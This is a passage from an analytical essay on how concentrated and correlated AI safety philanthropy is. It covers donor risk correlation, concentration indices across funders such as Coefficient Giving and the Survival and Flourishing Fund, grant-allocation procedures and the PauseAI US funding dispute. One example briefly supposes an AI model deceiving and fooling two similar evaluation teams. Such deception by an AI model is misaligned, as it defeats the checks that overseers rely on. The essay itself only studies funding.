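That can easily happen when projects back each other up. Trammell describes a simple model in which each increase in spending buys another safeguard and a catastrophe happens only if all the safeguards fail. Suppose one safeguard already exists and has a 10% chance of failing. Donors can add a second with the same chance of failing, and the correlation between the two failures is r. Then

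chance that both fail = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r.

Suppose two donors each fund a safeguard that has a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the second safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1%. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 10%. Correlation therefore reduces the expected good the donors do, so even donors who aren't risk-averse have reason to care about it. Two research teams that test an AI model for deception in the same way could have this problem, since a model that fools one might well fool the other.

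Correlation can also matter for harmful results. On the EA Forum, a defender of risk-neutral giving imagined 1,000 altruists whose projects each have an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing harm. If the projects are independent, about 800 will help and 200 will do harm, which could be an excellent result overall. The writer made an exception for projects that rest on shared beliefs. In the extreme case, the projects either all help or all do harm, with a one-in-five chance of harm. The expected number of harmful projects is still 200, but the expected harm could be much greater if a field that can recover from 200 harmful projects can't recover from 1,000 at once.

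### Four meanings of "one actor"

Someone who says that AI safety's funders are really one actor could mean that one person owns the money, that the funders' results are correlated, that they choose so similarly that one funder's choice is evidence of another's, or that they make decisions as a group. One of these can be true without another, and they affect the smallness argument differently.

A shared owner is the easiest to establish, since foundation accounts and grant records usually show whose money it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators all direct Jaan Tallinn's fortune. The smallness argument fails for an owner who supplies a large share of a field's money, however many people help to spend it. It also fails for an adviser who handles part of that fortune, because she is in the same position as one of Trammell's 1,000 managers. But it may still hold for an outsider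 who gives $10,000 to the same groups. A nurse with her savings in cash, for example, may be both a small donor and nearly independent of Tallinn's investments.

Donors' results can be correlated without a shared owner or any contact between them. Two strangers who put all their money into the same company will become rich or poor together. Showing that donors share risk in this way requires knowing what they own and how those assets have moved, or whether their grants depend on the same assumptions. Past data may mislead, because assets that usually move separately can fall together in a crisis. High correlation in donors' wealth defeats the smallness argument, and the example of the 1,000 donors shows how to estimate when. Correlation between grants matters if the projects are substitutes for each other, if harms compound, or if the donor dislikes risk to the world as a whole.

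Similar choices create a shared risk only when they lead people into bets that win or lose together. When each of the 1,000 donors had her own coin, they all accepted the bet for the same reason, so anyone who knew one donor's choice could have predicted the rest. But the coins landed independently, so the total was almost certain.

When many donors carry risk like a single one, a philosophical dispute about choice becomes relevant. Under causal decision theory, a person judges an act by what it is likely to bring about. Under evidential decision theory, she judges it by how well things would probably go, given the news that she had done it. The two theories can disagree when her choice is a sign of other people's choices but doesn't influence them.

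Suppose one coin flip settles all 1,000 donors' bets, and the donors think alike, can't communicate and must each bet everything or nothing. An evidential donor declines, because the others will probably choose as she does. If they all accept, the total will be worth $894 million, and if they all decline, the cause keeps its $1 billion. A causal donor should accept if she expects fewer than about 167 others to accept, and decline if she expects more. The danger is that all the donors expect the others to decline, so they all accept and the total is worth $894 million instead of $1 billion.

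But a causal donor can also notice that the others think as she does. "Everyone will decline" then can't be a reliable forecast, because it would lead everyone to accept, and "everyone will accept" would likewise lead everyone to decline. The only consistent forecast is that each donor has about a one-in-six chance of accepting, perhaps by rolling a die. If the donors can stake part of their money, both theories allow a simpler solution in which everyone stakes a sixth. The dispute between the theories therefore matters much less for people who want the same result than for people with conflicting interests.

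Derek Parfit gave another reason to think about the group in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes a thousand victims' pain worse by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause terrible suffering. Parfit argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. His argument is about what each torturer is responsible for, not whether one torturer's choice is evidence of another's.

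The donors with the shared coin hardly need Parfit's principle, because the last donor could already see that accepting would do $279,000 worth of damage. The principle would matter more if people dismissed each donor's contribution to a shared risk as too small to count.

Donors can fund the same groups without their choices being evidence of one another, because independent judges often agree about a very good project or a hopeless one. Close calls on which informed outsiders disagree would be a better test. If funders who hadn't consulted each other kept reaching the same answer in these cases, or if knowing one funder's decision clearly improved a forecast of another's, their judgements would probably have a common source. Even then, the smallness argument would fail only if the results of their bets were also correlated.

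The remaining possibility is a group agent, an idea that Christian List and Philip Pettit develop in *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent has aims and beliefs of its own and a way of acting on them. List and Pettit's work on voting shows why this takes more than adding up the members' opinions. Suppose three grantmakers agree to fund a project only if its method is sound and its team is capable:

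| | Method sound? | Team capable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grantmaker B | Yes | No | No |
| Grantmaker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions for funding the project, but a majority also votes against funding it. To act consistently, the group needs a further rule. For example, it could vote only on the conditions and fund the project if both pass, even though two of its three members oppose funding it. The group's decision then follows from its procedure and can differ from what most members would choose.

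A rule that commits the money would show that funders form a group agent, but friendship, regular meetings and a common reading list wouldn't. If such a group controls a large share of a field's funds, the smallness argument fails for its decisions, because it should consider the whole amount it controls. But the group is also well placed to limit the danger, because it can stake only a sixth of its money on a shared coin or send its members to look for different coins to bet on. A thousand donors who have agreed to do that could carry much less risk than a thousand strangers who all own the same shares.

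## How concentrated is AI safety funding?

Unlike the thousand donors in the earlier examples, who had $1 million each, the real funders of AI safety differ greatly in size. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, while the Long-Term Future Fund will probably give about $3 million. When funders differ this much, a field can have many of them and still depend mostly on one.

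### How the money grew

The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist sources spent about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2019 estimate covers only effective altruist sources, while the 2017 one was meant to cover all spending.

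Grant records allow a closer estimate for 2023. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, for a total of roughly $80 million.

Coefficient accounts for most of the growth since then. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

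Rough public estimates also exist for the other funders, including these four. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Manifund is an open platform on which individual "regrantors" make their own grant decisions. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, runs grant rounds modelled on those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

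| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AISTOF | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
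| **Total** | **554** | **1,793** |

The AISTOF figure is the $30 million it has raised, averaged over three years. The Long-Term Future Fund hasn't published a recent payout report, so its figure is a guess for both years.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

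Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is also the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. If four funders each give a quarter of the money, H is 4 × (¼)² = ¼, so 1/H is 4. When the shares are unequal, 1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same H.

The three funders of 2023 give an index of 0.47, which corresponds to 2.1 equal-sized funders. In 2025 Coefficient supplied 72% of the total in the table. The square of that share is 0.52, and the squares of the other funders' shares add only 0.02, so the index is about 0.54, or 1.8 equal-sized funders. For 2026 the index falls to about 0.37, or 2.7 equal-sized funders, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster than Coefficient. Funding has grown more than twentyfold since 2023, but the field has only gone from the equivalent of about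 two equal-sized funders to between two and three.

The higher the concentration index H, the more the field's total funding is likely to vary. Suppose each funder's budget varies independently, with a standard deviation of 30%. The standard deviation of the total is then √H × 30%, which is 3% with 100 equal funders but about 22% with the 2025 shares. If the funders' fortunes rose and fell together, the effective number of donors would be even smaller.

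Small donors hardly affect this calculation. Since H can't be lower than the largest share squared, a funder with 72% of the money keeps the equivalent number of equal-sized funders below 1/0.72² ≈ 1.9, even if a million people share the remaining 28%. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which was run for the general public and is now closing, reports more than 2,000 donors since August 2022 but only a little over $3.5 million in grants. That is about 1% of what Coefficient committed in one month.

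In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It gave the example of technical safety research, where it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI models were making the research more valuable. Its delay affected most of the field's money. Coefficient was glad that AISTOF had already funded some of the work, and then more than tripled its own technical grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

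### How reliable are the estimates?

The $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is a sum of grants on its public lists. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million may be lower because it leaves out some kinds of work. Using that figure lowers the 2025 index to 0.51, equivalent to 2.0 equal-sized funders, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

The $1 billion for 2026 is harder to interpret. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion to AI work from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders it advises. Coefficient's September figure of over $1 billion covers all its commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and isn't broken down by funder. If the other funders added, say, $300 million to the billion from Good Ventures, the index for 2026 would be 0.43 rather than 0.37.

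Longview's $350 million is extrapolated from about half a year of data. Its running total of money directed to AI risk rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, and the estimate doubles that rise. A few very large gifts could account for much of the rise, in which case the second half of the year might look quite different. The 2025 figure also isn't purely for AI. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives a slightly earlier total of over $50 million, which covers all of Longview's work on catastrophic and existential risks.

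The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least reliable in the table. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on AI resilience, life sciences, jobs and community programmes. AI safety is only part of AI resilience. The foundation's past giving offers little guidance, since it gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. Assuming that a quarter of the billion goes to AI safety gives $250 million, but $50 million would be about as easy to defend.

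Funding looks less concentrated in 2026 entirely because of these two estimates. If Longview directs only the $177 million it had reached by June and the OpenAI Foundation gives $50 million to AI safety, the index is 0.52, equivalent to 1.9 equal-sized funders and almost the same as in 2025.

Annual totals also depend on whether grants are counted when they are approved or when they are spent. Coefficient's recent grants include $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If each grant is counted in full in the year it was approved, funding in 2026 looks larger and more dependent on Coefficient than the grantees' budgets for that year would suggest, and funding in later years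 will look smaller than it is.

### Who counts as one funder?

Each row of the funding table is an organisation, but the index can also be calculated for the owners of the wealth, or with closely linked organisations combined. The 2025 results, using Coefficient's own $351 million, vary a good deal:

| What counts as one funder | Index | Equal-sized funders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each organisation in the funding table | 0.51 | 2.0 |
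| Each organisation, with Coefficient and Longview combined | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Each owner of the wealth | 0.32 to 0.35 | 2.8 to 3.1 |

The last row relies on an assumption, because Coefficient doesn't publish how much of its AI grant money came from each owner. Across all causes, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors also supplied one-fifth of its AI grants, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Good Ventures, supplied about $281 million of the field's $505 million. The low end of the range assumes that the other clients of Coefficient and Longview are many small owners, and the high end assumes that each group of clients is one person. If Good Ventures paid for nearly all of Coefficient's AI grants, the index by owner would be close to 0.5.

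Counting by owner therefore makes the field look less concentrated, though still heavily dependent on one couple. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's remaining personal fortune at about $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at roughly another $10 billion. The couple gave away more than $600 million to all causes in the 2025 fiscal year, so they have enough in reserve to remain the largest donors for a long time if they want to. (Part of the reserve is a stake in Anthropic, which ties it to the industry the grants are about.)

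The OpenAI Foundation, however, is far wealthier. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in March 2026, about six times the couple's $21 billion. A concentration index of these two fortunes would be 0.76, equivalent to 1.3 equal-sized owners. This figure would exaggerate the foundation's importance to AI safety today, since it has promised most of its giving to other causes. But the ranking of funders could change quickly if the foundation decided to spend heavily on AI safety.

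Part of the case for counting Coefficient and Longview as one actor is financial. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant of about $15.2 million towards Longview's operating costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* now lists the same grant at about $16 million, alongside several smaller ones. Longview would presumably be smaller without that support.

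But paying an adviser's salaries is different from choosing its grants, and Coefficient Giving says Longview advises donors independently. If Coefficient stopped supporting Longview, Longview's clients would still have their money, though they might give more slowly until they found other advice. It seems reasonable to treat 0.67 as an upper limit, reached only if the two organisations made the same judgements.

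Longview's total also mixes money it controls with money it only advises on. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that Longview's staff spend at their discretion. The fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. A count based on who makes the final decision would credit Longview with grants from its funds and each client with their own grants.

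Counting each Coefficient grantmaker as a separate funder would go too far, because they share a budget, an employer and a strategy. But a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Muehlhauser expected a new hire to move more than $30 million in her first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about that much to nearly 90 projects in 2025. If Coefficient's grantmakers really did decide independently, the judgement behind the grants would be much more varied than the ownership of the money.

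New donors may widen the gap between concentration measured by owner and concentration measured by grantmaker. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that people expect Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the wealth that the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings would create. If hundreds of newly rich employees gave through Coefficient, the index by owner would fall and the index by grantmaker would rise.

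### Counting the same dollar twice

Some money passes through two organisations in the funding table. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which now makes small grants of its own. AISTOF has made grants through Manifund. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund are among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund has itself relied on Coefficient, which gave it $3.1 million in 2023. That year, the fund granted about $6.7 million to all causes.

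These overlaps involve small amounts of money. BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund together account for $33 million of the $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Removing all four raises the index from 0.37 to 0.39.

An overlap between Coefficient and Longview could matter more. Coefficient connects the donors it advises with pooled funds, including Longview's. If such a donor gave $50 million to one of Longview's funds, both organisations could fairly claim to have directed it. Their published totals don't show how often this happens.

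Double counting has a larger effect on how many separate funders there appear to be. A small project with grants from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund lists three supporters, but Tuna and Moskovitz may have paid for part of each grant.

### Where does the field end?

The funding table is incomplete even for philanthropy. It omits the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, though Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports over $1 million for projects on frontier AI. Funders of that size don't visibly change the index. Omitting the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, matters more. If it had spent $50 million on AI safety in 2025 (an arbitrary figure), the field would have had the equivalent of 2.3 equal-sized funders instead of 2.0.

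Companies and governments also pay for safety work. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture spent an estimated $32 million on it in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million), based on the number of safety staff and the cost of each. Academic research added about $11 million, mostly from a US National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of that programme, so some money is double counted here too. Including these sources lowers the 2023 index from 0.47 to between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on whether the four companies are counted as four equal funders or as one. This is equivalent to around four equal-sized funders in total.

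Adding a source doesn't always make a field less concentrated. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $127 million) for a new taskforce on advanced AI models. If all of that counted as safety funding for 2023, the government would have supplied half of the year's total, and the index would be 0.32 even with the four companies counted as one.

Similar estimates for 2026 would have to include much larger company budgets. If five companies each spent $200 million on safety, adding them to the funding table would lower the index to 0.18, equivalent to 5.6 equal-sized funders. Some projects would be hard to assign to any one sector. One example, mentioned by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, is the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropic funders support together.

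Whether to include this money depends on what could replace a lost grant. If Coefficient stopped funding research on how to interpret AI models, company researchers might continue some of it. But they could hardly take over the work of outside groups that check the companies' claims or lobby for rules the companies oppose. For those groups, the narrower count, which covers only philanthropy, is the better guide.

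How concentrated the funding appears also depends on how AI safety is defined. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) defines its sector as the people and organisations that use private philanthropy to reduce extreme risks from AI. It separates this sector from the AI ethics movement, which has focused more on bias, transparency and the distribution of power, but acknowledges that both groups may work on deception, misinformation or independent auditing. A grant for auditing AI systems could therefore be counted in either group's total.

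Coefficient Giving seems to have used a fairly broad definition of AI safety when it compared funding for it with climate funding. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a 2024 total for AI safety of $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient's own $168 million for that year would be only 22% to 37% of that total.

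This is hard to reconcile with a share of around 70% the following year. Coefficient did double its giving in 2025, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference. The $168 million may leave out some of its policy grants, "about 20 times" is a loose estimate, and the wider total probably includes funders who don't appear in the table. A share of 37% would also allow the field to have as many as seven equal-sized funders. The evidence shows at most that Coefficient dominates the specialist funders in the table. Its share of everything that could reasonably count as AI safety philanthropy is much less certain.

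### When a single group depends on one funder

A field's concentration doesn't measure how much each grantee depends on a single funder. If ten equal funders each support a different group, and no group has a second funder, the field's concentration index is only 0.1, but each group would close if its funder left. If two equal funders split every grant evenly, the index is 0.5, but any group could lose one funder and keep half its budget.

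Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, and not only for financial safety. A conservative policy group is more persuasive if its funders are recognisably conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Other donors' money can therefore be worth more to these groups than the same amount from Good Ventures. Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

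But these grantees can't all get what they want. Coefficient's share of the field is the average of its share in each group's philanthropic income, weighted by the size of that income. Suppose it supplies 70% of the field's money, and half of the money goes to groups that take 50% of their income from it. The remaining groups must then take 90% on average, because

½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%.

Muehlhauser says one reason a good organisation can still be short of money is that it is trying to diversify its funding, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's. A group can turn down part of a Coefficient grant to stay under its limit, but then it has to do less work.

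The limit can also make a group's funding from Good Ventures rise and fall with its funding from others. If a group takes no more than half its income from Good Ventures, each new dollar from someone else allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match and presents it as a reason to give. The match also works in reverse. If a group with $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others loses $400,000 of the outside money, it would have to give up $400,000 from Good Ventures too, or abandon its limit when it has become more dependent on that one funder.

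## How alike are the funders' beliefs and choices?

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, appeals to funders who disagree about much else. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one donor's account of his choices, puts it in the top five. The same donor lists PauseAI US, a protest group that Open Philanthropy does not support, as a top candidate. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, two panels of evaluators recommended similar sums for Palisade, $477,000 and $441,000.

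Palisade may be a good bet. But many of these people read the same websites and know each other, so they could easily all have missed the same weakness. Counting owners or organisations can't show how many separate judgements are behind the field's grants.

### Shared grantees, staff and information

Several large grantees get money from more than one of the big funders, though this alone is weak evidence that the funders judge grants alike. Coefficient and Tallinn both fund RAND and MATS. Longview has funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $783,000 for it. The centre publishes Transformer, which Coefficient funds.

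The overlap in staff is clearest at the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2021, when Asya Bergal chaired it, the fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for up to $1.5 million and referred two grants to private funders (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). Bergal later worked at Open Philanthropy while still chair, but was stepping down in 2023 as the two organisations tried to become more independent of each other. That summer Tallinn was the main funder of a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, whose organiser had already made grants for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*Launching Lightspeed Grants*).

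The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Its managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and some of them will keep making grants there and at the ARM Fund (*Closing the LTFF*). So a donor who sees these three names may be looking at much the same grantmakers. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*), though one of the old managers plans to advise it.

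Opinions also spread between funders that share no staff. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* says the job includes writing memos that shape how the wider field thinks, building relationships with other funders, and talking to other grantmakers. Few people do this work, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there aren't enough of them. One persuasive memo could therefore influence how a large part of the field's money is spent.

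AI models may be another source of shared beliefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used them to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely a crash in the AI companies' value was. One cited Claude's estimate of 10% but said he would have guessed higher. If most evaluators start with the same model's answer, they may pick up the same mistake, although this colleague didn't just accept Claude's estimate.

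Grantees can also be alike. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes AI safety policy in Washington as a handful of advocacy groups "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking". This is one commentator's opinion, but if he is right, a donor could fund every group and still back only one or two strategies.

All these links could spread a belief between funders, but they don't show that this has happened. Tallinn's rounds also bring in new people. Of the six evaluators named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, three returned in 2025, all to specialist panels. None of the six is named on the 2025 main panel, though two of its members are anonymous.

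### How the S-process combines several opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use the S-process ("simulation process"). At the fund, evaluators discuss the projects and revise their marginal utility functions, which describe how much good each further dollar would do. An algorithm then has them take turns assigning money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, the evaluator's next slice of money goes to the project where she values it most.

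Suppose two evaluators each have $200,000 to assign in slices of $100,000. The table shows how many units of good each evaluator expects from a project's first and second slices.

| | Testing group | Training course | Protest group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluator A | 10, then 6 | 7, then 4 | −10, then −10 |
| Evaluator B | 1, then 0 | 6, then 3 | 9, then 5 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to the testing group. B gives the same amount to the protest group. A then gives $100,000 to the course, the best option left, which A values at 7. B would have valued the course's first $100,000 at 6, but A has just supplied it and B values the second at only 3, so he gives to the protest group again. The testing group and the course end up with $100,000 each, and the protest group with $200,000.

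If the evaluators had averaged their figures instead, the protest group would have scored below zero and received nothing, and the other two would have split the money equally. Averaging therefore hides disagreement that turn-taking preserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this effect. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes.

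This protects a field against a shared blind spot, because one person who sees what the others missed can act on it, but it also exposes the field to one person's mistake. If A is right about the protest group, B has done 20 units of harm with A's full knowledge.

The 2025 round mixed the two approaches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" to its human evaluators, which averaged everyone's figures and then acted as one more participant. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million. The research group FAR AI benefited especially, receiving $676,000 from the average and only $243,000 from the three panels combined.

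Even when the evaluators disagree, Tallinn's own opinion still matters a great deal, because he decides how much to defer to each of them. The fund had expected two specialist panels of three people, one on freedom and one on fairness, to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom panel ended up directing $14 million and the Fairness panel $1.8 million.

### How much did the 2025 evaluators disagree?

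The fund published what each panel recommended for 88 projects. The six-person Main panel recommended funding 60 of them and the Freedom panel 71, with 46 in common. The amounts often differed widely. The Main panel recommended $1.4 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Freedom panel $77,000. For PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour, the Main panel recommended $12,000 and the Freedom panel $1 million.

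If each panel divided $100 in these proportions, only $32 would go to the same places. Across all 88 projects, the correlation between the two panels' amounts is 0.03, so on the face of it, knowing what one panel gave to a project barely helps you predict what the other gave.

That overstates the disagreement. B gave nothing to the training course, although he thought well of it, because A had already funded it. A low figure from one panel may likewise mean that the other had already met the need. The list also leaves out the projects that every panel rejected, which would count as agreement. And the panels had different briefs, though the fund says that evaluators crossed those boundaries substantially.

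Some differences between the panels' grants may have nothing to do with judgement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $46,000 from the Main panel and $1.56 million from the Freedom panel, but two members of the Main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute and presumably had to stay out of the decision. The evaluators' original figures, from before the turn-taking, would be a much better guide to their judgement than the final amounts.

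### Does Lightcone Commons make funders more alike?

Oliver Habryka's post announcing the platform, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a simpler version of the S-process. Each evaluator and funder submits a "funding order", which starts with one project to support until a second becomes equally good, then supports both until a third does, and so on. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and let them choose the projects.

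Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. The *Lightcone Commons* announcement lists about $24 million for the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and around $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. If Tallinn wants to give a project up to $100,000 and Moskovitz up to $150,000, Tallinn pays two-thirds of the first $100,000, about $67,000. Moskovitz pays the other third and all of the last $50,000, about $83,000 in total.

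The platform could make funders' judgements more alike. Evaluators debate the projects, and funders can watch the debates and read most of the evaluations before choosing whom to follow. If the funders all choose the same popular evaluator, one opinion will determine how several fortunes are spent. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them some reason to say what funders want to hear.

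Other rules work against this. Funders may bring their own evaluators or ignore evaluators, and nobody can block another funder's grant. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by one of the first-round evaluators, stresses that funders can combine direct grants with other people's recommendations however they like.

The Commons comes close to a group decision in that the funders' choices depend on one another. Tallinn gives his $10 million only if other funders supply another $10 million, and if anyone changes a budget near the end, all the others may respond. The round closes only when every funder has approved their own list, and anyone who then fails to pay can't take part again. But the rules don't require the funders to agree on what is worth funding, so they share a procedure and some information while keeping separate aims. The sums are also only a little over 1% of what the field's main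 funders expect to give in 2026.

### Where the funders part ways

Tallinn's published priorities include restrictions on AI development, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Most of his grant money goes to AI, but his grants range widely. Habryka mentions grants for longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

Coefficient Giving says that its priorities are similar to those of Good Ventures, but that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative policy groups. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* also describes vetoes by Moskovitz on governance groups willing to work with the political right and on community building among "rationalists", the movement around the website LessWrong. Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure,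 which runs LessWrong, so Moskovitz's refusal didn't bind Tallinn. Moskovitz has since put money into Lightcone's new platform, where he can still decide which projects get it.

Funders have also disagreed about timing. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund backed technical research while Coefficient was still slow to expand its own funding for it, which is evidence that the two were not copying each other. The OpenAI Foundation has its own agenda, but its choices within AI safety are too recent to compare with other funders' choices.

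Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, changes its choices over time, but in 2024 it may have put most of its technical grant money into one idea about how to reduce risk. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a secondary summary, reports that 68% of roughly $50 million that year went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. The percentage probably refers to technical work alone, because the total is close to Coefficient's own figure for technical grants. The idea might be correct, but if measuring dangerous abilities doesn't lead anyone to act on them, most of those grants would disappoint together.

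There doesn't seem to be a comparable breakdown for 2025 or 2026. The 68% is very likely out of date, since Coefficient's technical grants have grown sharply. It also invited applications in 21 research areas in 2025, according to the same summary. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which mainly works on controlling untrustworthy models, runs on a $36 million grant. Resolution's grant for alignment research is also larger than Coefficient's total spending on technical work in 2024.

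### Why doesn't Coefficient support PauseAI US?

PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, says in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She says the real reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests".

More broadly, she complains that effective altruists assume safety work requires good relations with AI companies, so they dismiss anything that might put their access at risk. She also thinks they misjudge the purpose of a protest movement by counting only a full international pause as success. She argues that shifting public opinion also makes smaller safety measures easier to pass.

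Elmore's post asserts the motive without direct evidence. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gives outsiders a reason to look for bias, but a funder with no stake could have refused her too. One reply to Elmore suggests that people simply disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much people can achieve from inside the companies and how likely a catastrophe is. A grantmaker who doubted that protests work would turn her down for that reason alone.

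Other critics point to her manner. In 2026 the international organisation PauseAI, which is separate from Elmore's PauseAI US, publicly broke with her leadership over attacks on people's character (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). Several commenters defended her, some arguing that a confrontational group makes moderate demands look more acceptable. This quarrel came three years after the 2023 refusal, so her manner could explain the refusal only if Open Philanthropy already had the same worry.

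The grantmakers' backgrounds might also matter. One critic counts four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. People with research careers may see the merits of a research proposal more easily, which could produce the pattern Elmore describes without anyone trying to help Anthropic.

Other funders haven't all made the same choice. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant, nearly half the $440,000 annual budget Elmore had projected. She has also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter. However, a commenter on PauseAI's announcement claims that this fund has since blocked all money for PauseAI under a ban on funding advocacy. If so, the ban must be recent or fairly narrow, because in its 2025 round the fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group.

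Choosing between these explanations would require a comparison with similar groups. If Coefficient also turned down polite, well-run campaigns for a pause, Elmore's tone would look less important. If it funded groups that press for rules Anthropic opposes, her charge would look weaker. Funders rarely publish their refusals, so outsiders mostly see only the grants they make.

### Common evidence or common error?

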